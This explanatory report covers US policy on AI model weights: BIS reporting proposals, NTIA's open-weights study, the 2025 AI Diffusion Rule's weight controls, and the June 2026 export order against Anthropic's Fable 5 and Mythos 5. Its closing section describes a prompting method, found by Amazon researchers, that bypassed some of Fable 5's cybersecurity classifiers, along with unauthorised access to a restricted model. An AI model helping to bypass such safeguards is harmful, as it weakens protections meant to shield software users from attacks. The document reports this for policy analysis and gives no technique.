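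Owners of computing clusters would also report, starting at a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in just under 12 days, although real training runs are slower. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that the survey would take new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. It also noted that the model threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use. The proposal was therefore mostly a way to learn about the next generation of models before their release.

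### Should the government restrict open weights?

Biden's order left open whether the government should limit the publication of weights. In it, he asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications policy, to consult the public and recommend an approach. NTIA received more than 300 comments and published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, on July 30, 2024.

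NTIA used the marginal-risk test that Kapoor and colleagues had proposed earlier that year, and applied it to benefits as well as harms. On biological and chemical weapons, it accepted that a capable open model could help people without expert training, but found too little evidence to say how much open weights increased the danger. In cybersecurity, open models could help both attackers and defenders. The evidence of harm was stronger for sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented, which people were already making with open image models.

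NTIA also considered that rivals could adapt American weights for military use, but that foreign users might turn to models from elsewhere if the United States restricted its own developers. The benefits of releasing weights included wider participation in research, the ability to use a model without sending private data to its developer, and more competition. NTIA expected only a limited gain in competition, because chips, data and skilled staff would remain concentrated in a few firms.

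NTIA considered three approaches. The government could restrict the weights of some models, for instance by banning their publication or requiring a licence. It could monitor the field and prepare to act. Or it could accept open release and perhaps promote it. NTIA chose monitoring because it judged that the evidence did not justify restrictions at that time but did not rule them out for the future.

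NTIA recommended that agencies collect evidence through research, tests and audits, covering both open and closed models. They would then compare indicators of risk with thresholds set in advance. If a model or class of models crossed a threshold, the government could respond with measures such as restricting access to weights. NTIA left the thresholds for later work and acknowledged that the government did not yet have enough expertise or capacity to monitor many of the risks.

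Nobody can undo a release, so monitoring works only if it gives warning beforehand. NTIA's best answer was that closed models could provide that warning. If open models trail the leading closed ones, officials can see a dangerous ability in a closed model and act before anyone publishes an equivalent. A week before NTIA's report, Meta had published Llama 3.1, whose largest version took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, a little over a third of the reporting threshold. NTIA's approach was reasonable while open models still trailed, provided that officials had information about the leading companies' closed models. The reports required by Biden's order were their main legal means of getting it.

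### January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. BIS had not finalized its proposed rule, so the planned quarterly reports never began. BIS could still use the Defense Production Act to survey an industry, but no standing order now required it to ask AI companies about their weights. NTIA's recommendations had never been binding.

Some voluntary arrangements remained, including the companies' 2023 promises, which did not depend on the order. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had also agreed to let the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body, test major new models before and after release. Neither arrangement gave the government power to delay a model's release.

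Congress had not passed the ENFORCE Act, a 2024 bill to give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) clearer authority over exports of AI systems. A week before Trump took office in January 2025, BIS used its existing powers to issue a rule creating Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, which covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. The entry did not cover published weights, and court cases from the 1990s over encryption software suggested that any attempt to ban the publication of weights would raise free-speech objections. At the end of January, an American company could still publish a new model's weights without getting the federal government's permission or notifying it.

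## How did the 2025 export rule treat model weights?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, mainly covered chips, but it also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, made exceptions for close allies, and capped the amount most other countries could receive. The rule covered both chips and weights because a hostile state could get a leading model either by training one on American chips or by obtaining a copy of a finished one.

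The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until May 15, and some of the security conditions were not due until January 2026. Two days before the May deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

### Which weights the entry covered

The new control-list entry, ECCN 4E091, applied to models whose training took 10^26 operations or more, the same figure Biden's 2023 order had used for its reporting requirement. Fine-tuning and other later training counted towards the total. BIS called computing power a reasonable proxy for a model's abilities, citing research that performance rises with computing power when the architecture stays the same, and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. The measure is also practical because developers fix a computing budget before they start, so a company would know in advance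 whether its next model would reach the threshold.

BIS gave two reasons for setting the line at 10^26. Companies already stored the weights of smaller models all over the world, and foreign developers offered similar models, so controlling those would achieve little. Government experts also expected models at 10^26, which BIS called the next generation, to make it significantly easier to carry out activities that threaten national security. The entry was therefore aimed at models that were about to appear. BIS knew of no open-weight model above the line, and it had noted in its 2024 proposal that few if any models of any kind had reached it. In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3, whose training the research group Epoch AI estimated at several times 10^26.

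The rule did not count collecting and preparing training data as training operations. This could have mattered for distillation. A developer might spend 3 × 10^26 operations on a large model, use it to generate training text, and spend 5 × 10^25 operations training a smaller model on that text. If generating the text counted as preparing data, the smaller model would have stayed below the rule's threshold.

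BIS excluded all published weights from the rule. It judged that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because their developers had used less computing power and partly because the developers of closed models had better methods, which they kept secret. It also thought the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now". Small research groups could study the safety of open models, and small firms had used them to build products such as leading translation software. BIS cited NTIA's 2024 report and promised to keep monitoring the risks.

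As a result, an American company with a controlled model needed permission to send the weights privately to one firm in Brazil, but could post the same file online for everyone, including firms in China. One of the rule's supplements states that its provisions do not prevent anyone from intentionally publishing weights. BIS was relying on commercial interest to keep weights private, since a company that has spent heavily on a model rarely wants to give it away.

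Another exclusion covered closed models that were weaker than the best published one. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal such a model when a better one was free to download. The threshold could therefore rise whenever anyone published a stronger model, without a new decision by BIS. Even a Chinese company could free an American competitor's closed model from U.S. control by publishing a stronger one. A company could decide for itself whether its model qualified, using guidance from BIS or a technical opinion from the U.S. AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or it could ask BIS for a ruling.

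This exclusion was awkwardly worded. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), described the exempt models as those "less powerful than the most advanced open-weight models". The entry itself compared training operations, exempting a model trained with fewer operations than it would take to train one that matched the most advanced published model on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks.

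Those two tests can give different answers because developers differ greatly in how much ability they get from the same computing power. *Compute-intensive models*, a database of large training runs, lists Meta's Llama 3.1 at 3.8 × 10^25 operations. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek published V3, which uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of Llama's total, yet V3 did better on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. A developer with DeepSeek's methods therefore needs far fewer operations to match V3 than one with Meta's. If officials used the lower number, they could end up controlling a wasteful company's model even though a better one was free to download, while the higher number could exempt an efficient company's model that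 beat every published one.

### Additional training of published models

BIS also wanted to let companies do ordinary fine-tuning on published weights and keep the result private. According to the preamble, BIS's introduction to the rule, the new model stayed exempt if the added training was no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or 25%, whichever was higher.

Accounts of these numbers differ. Two law firms' summaries, ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* and Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, give the fixed amount as 2.5 × 10^25. Accounts may also differ on what the 25% is a percentage of. The preamble ties it to the operations needed to match the most advanced published model, while Perkins Coie describes it as a share of the new model's total training.

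On either account, the percentage matters more than the fixed amount. The following calculation uses the preamble's version and assumes that the starting model is the most advanced one published and that matching it would take as many operations as its own training did. An extra 2 × 10^25 operations can bring a model to 10^26 only if the published model already had at least 8 × 10^25. At or above that level, 25% of the published model's total is at least 2 × 10^25, so the percentage sets the limit. A model built from a smaller one with extra training within the fixed allowance stays below 10^26 and does not need the exemption.

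### Three cases

Suppose an American company has a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. The most advanced published model took 4 × 10^25, and matching it would take about as many. ECCN 4E091 controls the closed model's weights because they are unpublished, the model's training used more than 10^26 operations, and that was more computing power than a developer would need to match the most advanced published model.

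If a competitor then publishes a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, and it performs as well as expected for that amount of computation, the American company's model falls below the new threshold and the entry no longer controls it. The company doesn't have to publish anything or wait for BIS to amend the list. Its weights are still subject to the EAR, so the end-use and end-user rules continue to apply. But if a developer could match the published model's performance with 2 × 10^26 operations, the entry still covers the company's model.

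In the third case, a company downloads the most advanced published model, which took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and trains it further in private. Under the preamble's measure, the new weights are exempt if the company adds no more than 5 × 10^25 operations. If it adds 4 × 10^25, they are exempt even though the total is 2.4 × 10^26. If it adds 8 × 10^25, they are controlled. An addition of 6 × 10^25 is 30% of the published model's training but only 23% of the new total, so the weights are controlled under the preamble's measure and exempt under Perkins Coie's.

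### The test applied to models of 2026

Developers of leading closed models rarely publish how many operations they used in training, so anyone applying the test to the models of 2026 has to estimate. Leading closed models such as Anthropic's Fable 5 were very probably above the 10^26 line. Nvidia's H100 chip has a theoretical speed of about 10^15 operations per second. A cluster of 100,000 of them, which xAI had in 2024, would reach 10^26 in about 29 days at 40% of that speed. Companies have since built larger clusters with faster chips.

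It is much harder to say whether any of them would have been exempt because of a published model. Kimi K3, whose full weights the Chinese company Moonshot uploaded on July 27, was one candidate for the most advanced published model in the summer of 2026. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that K3 beat every rival in blind tests by developers on a leaderboard for frontend coding (writing the parts of a website that users see). BIS's test called for an aggregate of benchmarks, and a model can lead on one skill while trailing on others.

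If matching Kimi K3 across the board took 8 × 10^25 operations, its publication would have changed nothing, because the rule already exempted models below 10^26. If it took 3 × 10^26, every closed model between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 would have been released from control the day Kimi K3 was published. An estimate of Kimi K3's own training total would not show which figure was right, for the same reason that V3's did not. Officials would have had to decide whose training methods to assume. BIS never enforced the rule, so no exporter needed that decision.

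### Who could receive controlled weights

BIS required a licence to send controlled weights to any country, including close allies. It reasoned that after a single lapse, a terrorist group could keep the model's full abilities permanently, and copies could spread anywhere in the world at once. BIS also noted that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. With a worldwide requirement, it could examine risky transfers and attach conditions to the rest.

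BIS would apply a presumption of denial to most recipients outside the allied countries. The preamble is inconsistent about the scope of this presumption. One passage applies it to every application involving the weights of the most advanced models, while another sets a presumption of approval for allied destinations. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a database copy, reproduces the binding text for most parts of the rule. That text applies the presumption of denial to users whose headquarters, or whose parent company's headquarters, are outside the United States and 18 listed allies, including Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. BIS chose places where it thought the government had measures against diversion and companies would put advanced AI to good use.

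Companies from the listed places usually did not need to apply for a licence. A new licence exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization, let them receive controlled weights almost anywhere if they stored them securely. The exception did not cover Macau or countries under a U.S. arms embargo, such as China. An American developer could therefore keep its weights in its own data centre in Brazil, or in one that a Japanese cloud company ran there, but it could not use the exception to give them to a Brazilian company, even at that company's London office.

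Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) points out that the countries left off the list included members of NATO and the European Union, as well as Israel and Singapore. Companies from those countries had much better access to chips than companies from China, but faced the same presumption of denial for weights.

The rule controlled copies of the weights, but customers everywhere could still use the models over the internet because BIS imposed no new restrictions on access through apps and APIs. BIS argued that by controlling where the weights were stored, it could allow "continued global access" to the models' abilities. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which relied on other powers, restricted use as well.

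American AI companies employ many foreign researchers, and sharing controlled weights with them would have been a deemed export. BIS waived the licence requirement for permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or another listed place. The EAR define these employees as people employed for at least a year, along with certain long-term contract staff. A foreign student on a three-month internship, for example, would not have qualified.

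### Security conditions

To use the exception for weights, a company had to keep them in a facility that met three sets of conditions. The first covered the data centre as a whole, which had to meet the security standards the U.S. government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a response time of 15 minutes.

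The second set covered the weights themselves. The company had to store them on devices that no other organisation used. It also had to review every connection that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, and limit how much data could flow out. If the limit was high enough for the weights to be transferred out within six months, the connection had to be a narrow, well-defined interface, such as one that only answers requests or runs fine-tuning jobs.

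The six-month test is stricter for smaller files. Removing a 2-terabyte file in that time would require a rate of about 127 kilobytes per second, or about 32,000 tokens of English text per second at four bytes each. A popular chatbot produces more than that for all its users together, so a company hosting a model of that size for the public would have had to use a narrow interface. For a 140-gigabyte file, the limit falls to about 9 kilobytes per second.

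Finally, the company had to vet its staff. It could not give unescorted access to anyone on a U.S. sanctions list or anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country. People who had worked for companies from those countries needed extra checks. The company also had to run a programme to detect insiders who might misuse their access. These conditions were the part of the rule most directly aimed at theft, and they applied to weights abroad. A developer that kept its weights in the United States and exported nothing did not need the exception, so it had no duties under it.

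### Models trained abroad

Companies could have avoided a control limited to American weights by training their models in another country. BIS therefore used a foreign direct product rule, which extends U.S. jurisdiction to foreign-made goods produced with specified American technology. Under the new version, closed weights above the threshold were subject to the EAR if the developer had trained them on advanced chips that were also subject to the EAR. BIS treated the chips as major components of a plant and the weights as the plant's product. It argued that weights trained abroad with U.S. technology are just as dangerous as those trained in the United States.

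For example, a French company that used Nvidia chips in Norway to train a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations could send the weights to a Japanese customer under the exception, if the customer stored them securely. It would need a U.S. licence to sell a copy to an Indian company, and BIS would presume against granting it. Further training on other chips would not remove the weights from U.S. jurisdiction. The rule would not cover a developer that used no chips under BIS's jurisdiction.

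Gibson Dunn called the scope of this provision "breathtaking", since nearly all advanced chips depend on some American technology, and few closed models anywhere would have fallen outside it. The firm also doubted that the provision would work. BIS had already written such rules faster than it could enforce them abroad, and it was unclear how foreign developers would learn that the rule applied to them or whether they would accept that it did. The provision was probably most effective against large foreign companies that needed a steady supply of American chips and could not risk offending BIS.

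BIS also tried to control these models during training. It added a warning for American cloud companies that rent computing power to customers from outside the listed places. If a customer was training a model that would fall under ECCN 4E091, the cloud company should ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. If so, the cloud company had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. A cloud company that ignored the warning risked liability for aiding a violation. Chip buyers using the licence exception had to promise not to rent out enough computing power for such training to companies from outside the listed places.

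### The fight over the rule

Industry opposition began before BIS published the rule and centred on chips. On January 7, 2025, the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The group argued that the planned rule would arbitrarily limit American companies' sales of computing systems abroad and cede the market to foreign competitors. It also warned against rushing such a complex rule through in the administration's last days. The two versions of the presumption of denial suggest that this warning had some merit.

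On the day BIS announced the rule, Nvidia complained that officials had drafted more than 200 pages in secret without proper review by Congress, that the controls extended to technology already found in ordinary gaming computers, and that they would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. Nvidia had a large commercial stake because the rule capped licensed sales to most countries at 790 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip speed, from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100 chips per country. Buyers could get more by qualifying for special status, and small orders did not count toward the cap.

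Officials defended the rule as a way to spread AI abroad while keeping its most dangerous parts in trusted hands. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries. BIS applied the argument for a head start to countries instead of companies, saying that a staged spread would give governments time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop protections before the weights were available worldwide. Anthropic also supported the rule in April 2025 but asked for changes to its treatment of countries outside the allied group.

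The two sides disagreed most about what foreign buyers would do if they could not get American products. If buyers had no good alternative, the United States could demand security measures in return for access. If Chinese suppliers could soon offer something comparable, the same demands would drive customers away and protect little. BIS partly addressed this problem for weights by having the control lapse when someone published an equally good model. The limits on chips were fixed quotas with no similar provision.

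After Trump took office, it was unclear whether the rule would survive. He had ordered a review of export controls, asking officials to strengthen America's technological edge and close loopholes. At the end of January, Gibson Dunn advised companies to prepare for the rule because the firm expected enough of it to survive. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had received 67 public comments when the comment period closed in May.

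On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. The department called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply it. His instruction covered the whole rule, including the entry for model weights, which had hardly come up in the public dispute.

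### Eighteen months on the books

BIS had not repealed anything, although the announcement came across as a repeal, as Akin's title shows. Some commentators accordingly date the repeal to the first half of 2025. An agency has to issue another rule to remove a regulation, and the department had only said that it intended to, so ECCN 4E091 stayed on the Commerce Control List. The department's own wording was inconsistent. It wrote in the web version of the press release that it had "announced" a rescission, and in the PDF that it had "initiated" one.

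In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the announcement was a rule. If so, the Congressional Review Act required the department to submit it to Congress before it could take effect. The department answered that it had only taken the first step toward a new regulation and told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion.

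GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision of May 12, 2026, accepted only part of this. GAO agreed that the repeal was still just a plan, but found that the refusal to enforce was a final decision that applied to every exporter, and so a rule that the department should have sent to Congress. GAO contrasted it with an earlier case in which the Education Department paused penalties for missed student loan payments. Those borrowers still owed the money, with interest still growing, whereas exporters' duties under the AI Diffusion Rule no longer had any practical effect. GAO also said that the rule remained legally in force until the department completed its repeal. The decision could embarrass the department, but GAO has no power to make BIS enforce a regulation.

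The published regulations still required a developer to get a licence before sending controlled weights to an Indian customer, but the agency that issued licences had said it would not punish anyone for exporting without one. The law firm Pillsbury described companies as making their own risk-based decisions about compliance. A cautious company might have followed the rule anyway, because officials can withdraw a promise not to enforce a regulation much more easily than they can restore a repealed one.

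BIS tried once to issue a replacement during this period. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), it sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13. The government had stated in its published agenda that BIS would rescind "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule, which left unclear whether the entry for weights would be rescinded.

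The uncertainty also affected older controls. In 2023, BIS had required a licence to send certain advanced chips to companies with Chinese parents, even when the buyer was in a third country. The AI Diffusion Rule moved that requirement to another part of the regulations, so exporters asked whether the refusal to enforce the new rule had also suspended the old requirement. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that BIS answered at the end of May 2026 that the requirement still applied. There was no older requirement for weights, because the regulations had no entry for them before January 2025.

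Because exporters never had to comply, the rule left no record of licences granted or refused, of what secure storage cost, or of whether foreign developers would accept American jurisdiction over their weights. Chinese developers published increasingly capable models in 2025 and 2026, but this is not evidence that a control on American closed weights fails, since BIS was not applying one. The absence of a known disaster also does not show that the control was unnecessary. The rule's text does show one way to exempt foreign employees, tie the control to what was already public, and leave hosted access open. It also has faults that a future drafter could correct, chiefly that its test refers to a model's ability but measures the number of computing operations used in training. The entry for weights lost its force because of a dispute over chip sales, which shows the political risk of regulating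 weights and chips together.

BIS removed ECCN 4E091 through an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* reports. The new rule controls chips and remote computing (using chips in a distant data centre over the internet). These controls affect who can train or run a large model, but they do not cover the transfer of a finished weights file from one computer to another. An American company sending a closed model's weights to a firm in Brazil no longer has to count training operations or compare its model with the best published one. It still has to check who the recipient is and what the recipient plans to do with the weights, and BIS can still require a licence by sending it an is-informed letter.

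## What happened to Anthropic's models in June 2026?

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export powers against two models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. These powers were separate from the department's rule on model weights, which it had stopped enforcing thirteen months before. The dispute grew out of how Anthropic handled a model it had held back in April.

### Project Glasswing

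Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it.

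Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme to give defenders a head start, began with eleven outside organisations: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. All were to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

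Participants reached the model through Anthropic's API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These services all host the model, so joining did not give anyone the weights. Outsiders also reached the restricted model in April, using information from a data breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations to join the preview, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. The expansion caused friction with the government. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that officials approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. Citing the Washington Post, it says one addition was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials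 suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. Some reports identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House first threatened export controls over a case of this kind a couple of weeks before it used them. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Anthropic's next release. Officials were therefore already considering export controls when they heard about the problem that led to them.

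### One model, two products

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. The classifiers pass a request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, when it looks risky and is about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation. Mythos 5 has fewer of these safeguards. The classifiers were therefore the only barrier between the public and abilities that Anthropic had called too dangerous for general release two months earlier.

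To strengthen these safeguards, Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless and kept customers' data for 30 days to spot misuse. In the weeks before the launch, the U.S. government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic had said at launch that narrower jailbreaks were likely to exist.

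The government's view of the launch is less certain. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed officials of its plans several times and that they had not objected. A person close to the company went further, telling Reuters that the government had approved the release. Both claims come from Anthropic's side. The executive order that set up a voluntary review of new models was only a week old at the time.

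### The order of June 12

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 after its release and found a way to prompt it that bypassed some of its cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, in which it had invested at least $13 billion. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they asked him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan heard this account from people familiar with Amazon, but a source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

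On Friday, June 12, at 1 p.m. Washington time, an official told Anthropic that it had 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. Anthropic did not do so, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

The letter required Anthropic to obtain an individual licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The requirement expressly included deemed exports, so it covered foreign staff in Anthropic's offices. It applied immediately and until further notice, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for ignoring it.

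He cited two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in an analysis on Mondaq (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS send "is-informed" letters about the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the first power before. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using military-intelligence grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. Lawyers also dispute whether either power applies to a model that stays on its developer's servers.

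News agencies that saw the letter described its reasoning differently. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters reported that he cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would deploy the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, The Straits Times, 2026). Both reports could be accurate if Lutnick named the kind of risk that section 744.22 requires but gave no facts to show that it existed. Anthropic said that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

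On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick a letter asking which technical evaluations his department had relied on, who had carried them out, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They requested answers by June 26. On August 3, five senators were still asking the administration what standards it used to decide that a model was dangerous enough to restrict.

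### Why everyone lost access

Lutnick's order included one rule about places and another about people. Anthropic could have mostly complied with the first by blocking foreign internet addresses, although a virtual private network can disguise a user's location. But this would not have blocked a French citizen working in Chicago, whose connection looks the same as her American neighbour's. The R Street Institute, a think tank, points out that people sign up for services like Anthropic's with an email address and are not asked their nationality. Asking for citizenship would not have been enough either, because the order did not cover green-card holders, who are not citizens.

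Anthropic could not check all its users' documents in one evening, so it shut both models down worldwide. Users lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

R Street is right that compliance with the nationality rule was completely impossible on the night of June 12, but this is not true in general. Companies can verify identities if they have time, as OpenAI does for its programme for cyber defenders. A grace period of a few weeks, or a temporary exemption for existing business customers, would have let Anthropic keep at least some users.

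The government intervened three days after release, so the episode provides as much evidence about intervening after release as about intervening before it. The late intervention was possible only because Anthropic had kept the weights, and waiting made the shutdown more disruptive because customers had begun to build on the model. The government also had an earlier chance to object. Either its testers missed a serious weakness, or they judged the safeguards good enough and other officials later disagreed. In the second case, more testing would not have prevented the shutdown.

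### Two accounts of the dispute

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology and former AI czar, gave the administration's side on X the next day. He wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the bypass or withdraw Fable 5. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration then "reluctantly" issued the order. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety and said the company could easily resolve the matter. He said this was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside the government, so his account is partly second-hand.

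Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said it had seen evidence only of a narrow bypass, which had given nobody abilities beyond those of other public models. It added that recalling models for such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. The company wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute.

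Both sides agree that before officials sent the letter, they asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, and that Anthropic did not comply. They disagree about how much warning the company had. One official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic, but the company's source said the 1 p.m. call came without details of the threat. An official told Fox Business that Anthropic had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to the company denied there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Nearly all of this comes from anonymous participants with reputations to protect, and no published record of the calls resolves the differences.

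By the marginal-risk standard, the bypass added very little risk. Anthropic later reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce Amazon's results. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with it. Anthropic ran the tests and chose the reviewer, so neither the tests nor the review is independent, but the government published no tests that contradict them.

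Officials had a stronger argument about what a more serious bypass might unlock. One told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same threat because none had reached the level of Mythos. That is a good reason to watch Fable 5 more closely than weaker models, but it does not show that Amazon's researchers had unlocked those higher abilities.

The government's reasons also depended on who was speaking. Sacks wrote about the bypass and Lutnick about foreign military intelligence. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a person familiar with the matter who gave a third reason, that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which organisation it was or how the White House knew, and Anthropic said officials had not raised the subject when they discussed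 the bypass. A bypass calls for better filters, while a leak to China calls for closer vetting of partners. The ban on foreigners shut out Canadian hospitals and British banks but would not have stopped an American criminal from using the bypass.

Some observers suspected another motive, though the public evidence doesn't settle whether they were right. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The government then labelled it a supply-chain risk, which it had never done to an American company, and Anthropic sued. Sacks denied any connection with the June order. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Dean Ball, a policy expert who had briefly worked for the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was part of a legal campaign against Anthropic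 or a result of extreme caution about national security.

### The exemption and the lifting

Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts believe no developer can currently build. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown then met Lutnick and other senior officials while Amodei stayed in the background, which reduced friction, according to Fortune (2026).

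On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter. Under its main terms, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. More than 100 U.S. institutions regained access, including companies and government agencies, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). The list removed the practical difficulty of the first order, because Anthropic could now check a customer's name instead of every user's nationality. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

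The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so for four days a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could lawfully use the version with fewer safeguards but not the version made safe for the public. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI also limited the release of its new model GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models in a third letter on June 30. He explained that Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models" (Financial Times, quoted in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026).

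By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in more than 99% of cases the classifier blocked the technique Amazon had found, but that it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tried the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's testers thought well of the filters that Lutnick's order had treated as inadequate.

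Anthropic made four promises to the government:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials earlier and wider access before release, along with the safeguards, so that they can test both.
- It will quickly investigate serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, tell the government about them, and share the new safeguards for testing.
- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and supply computing power for official tests.
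- It will work with the government and other companies on a common, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

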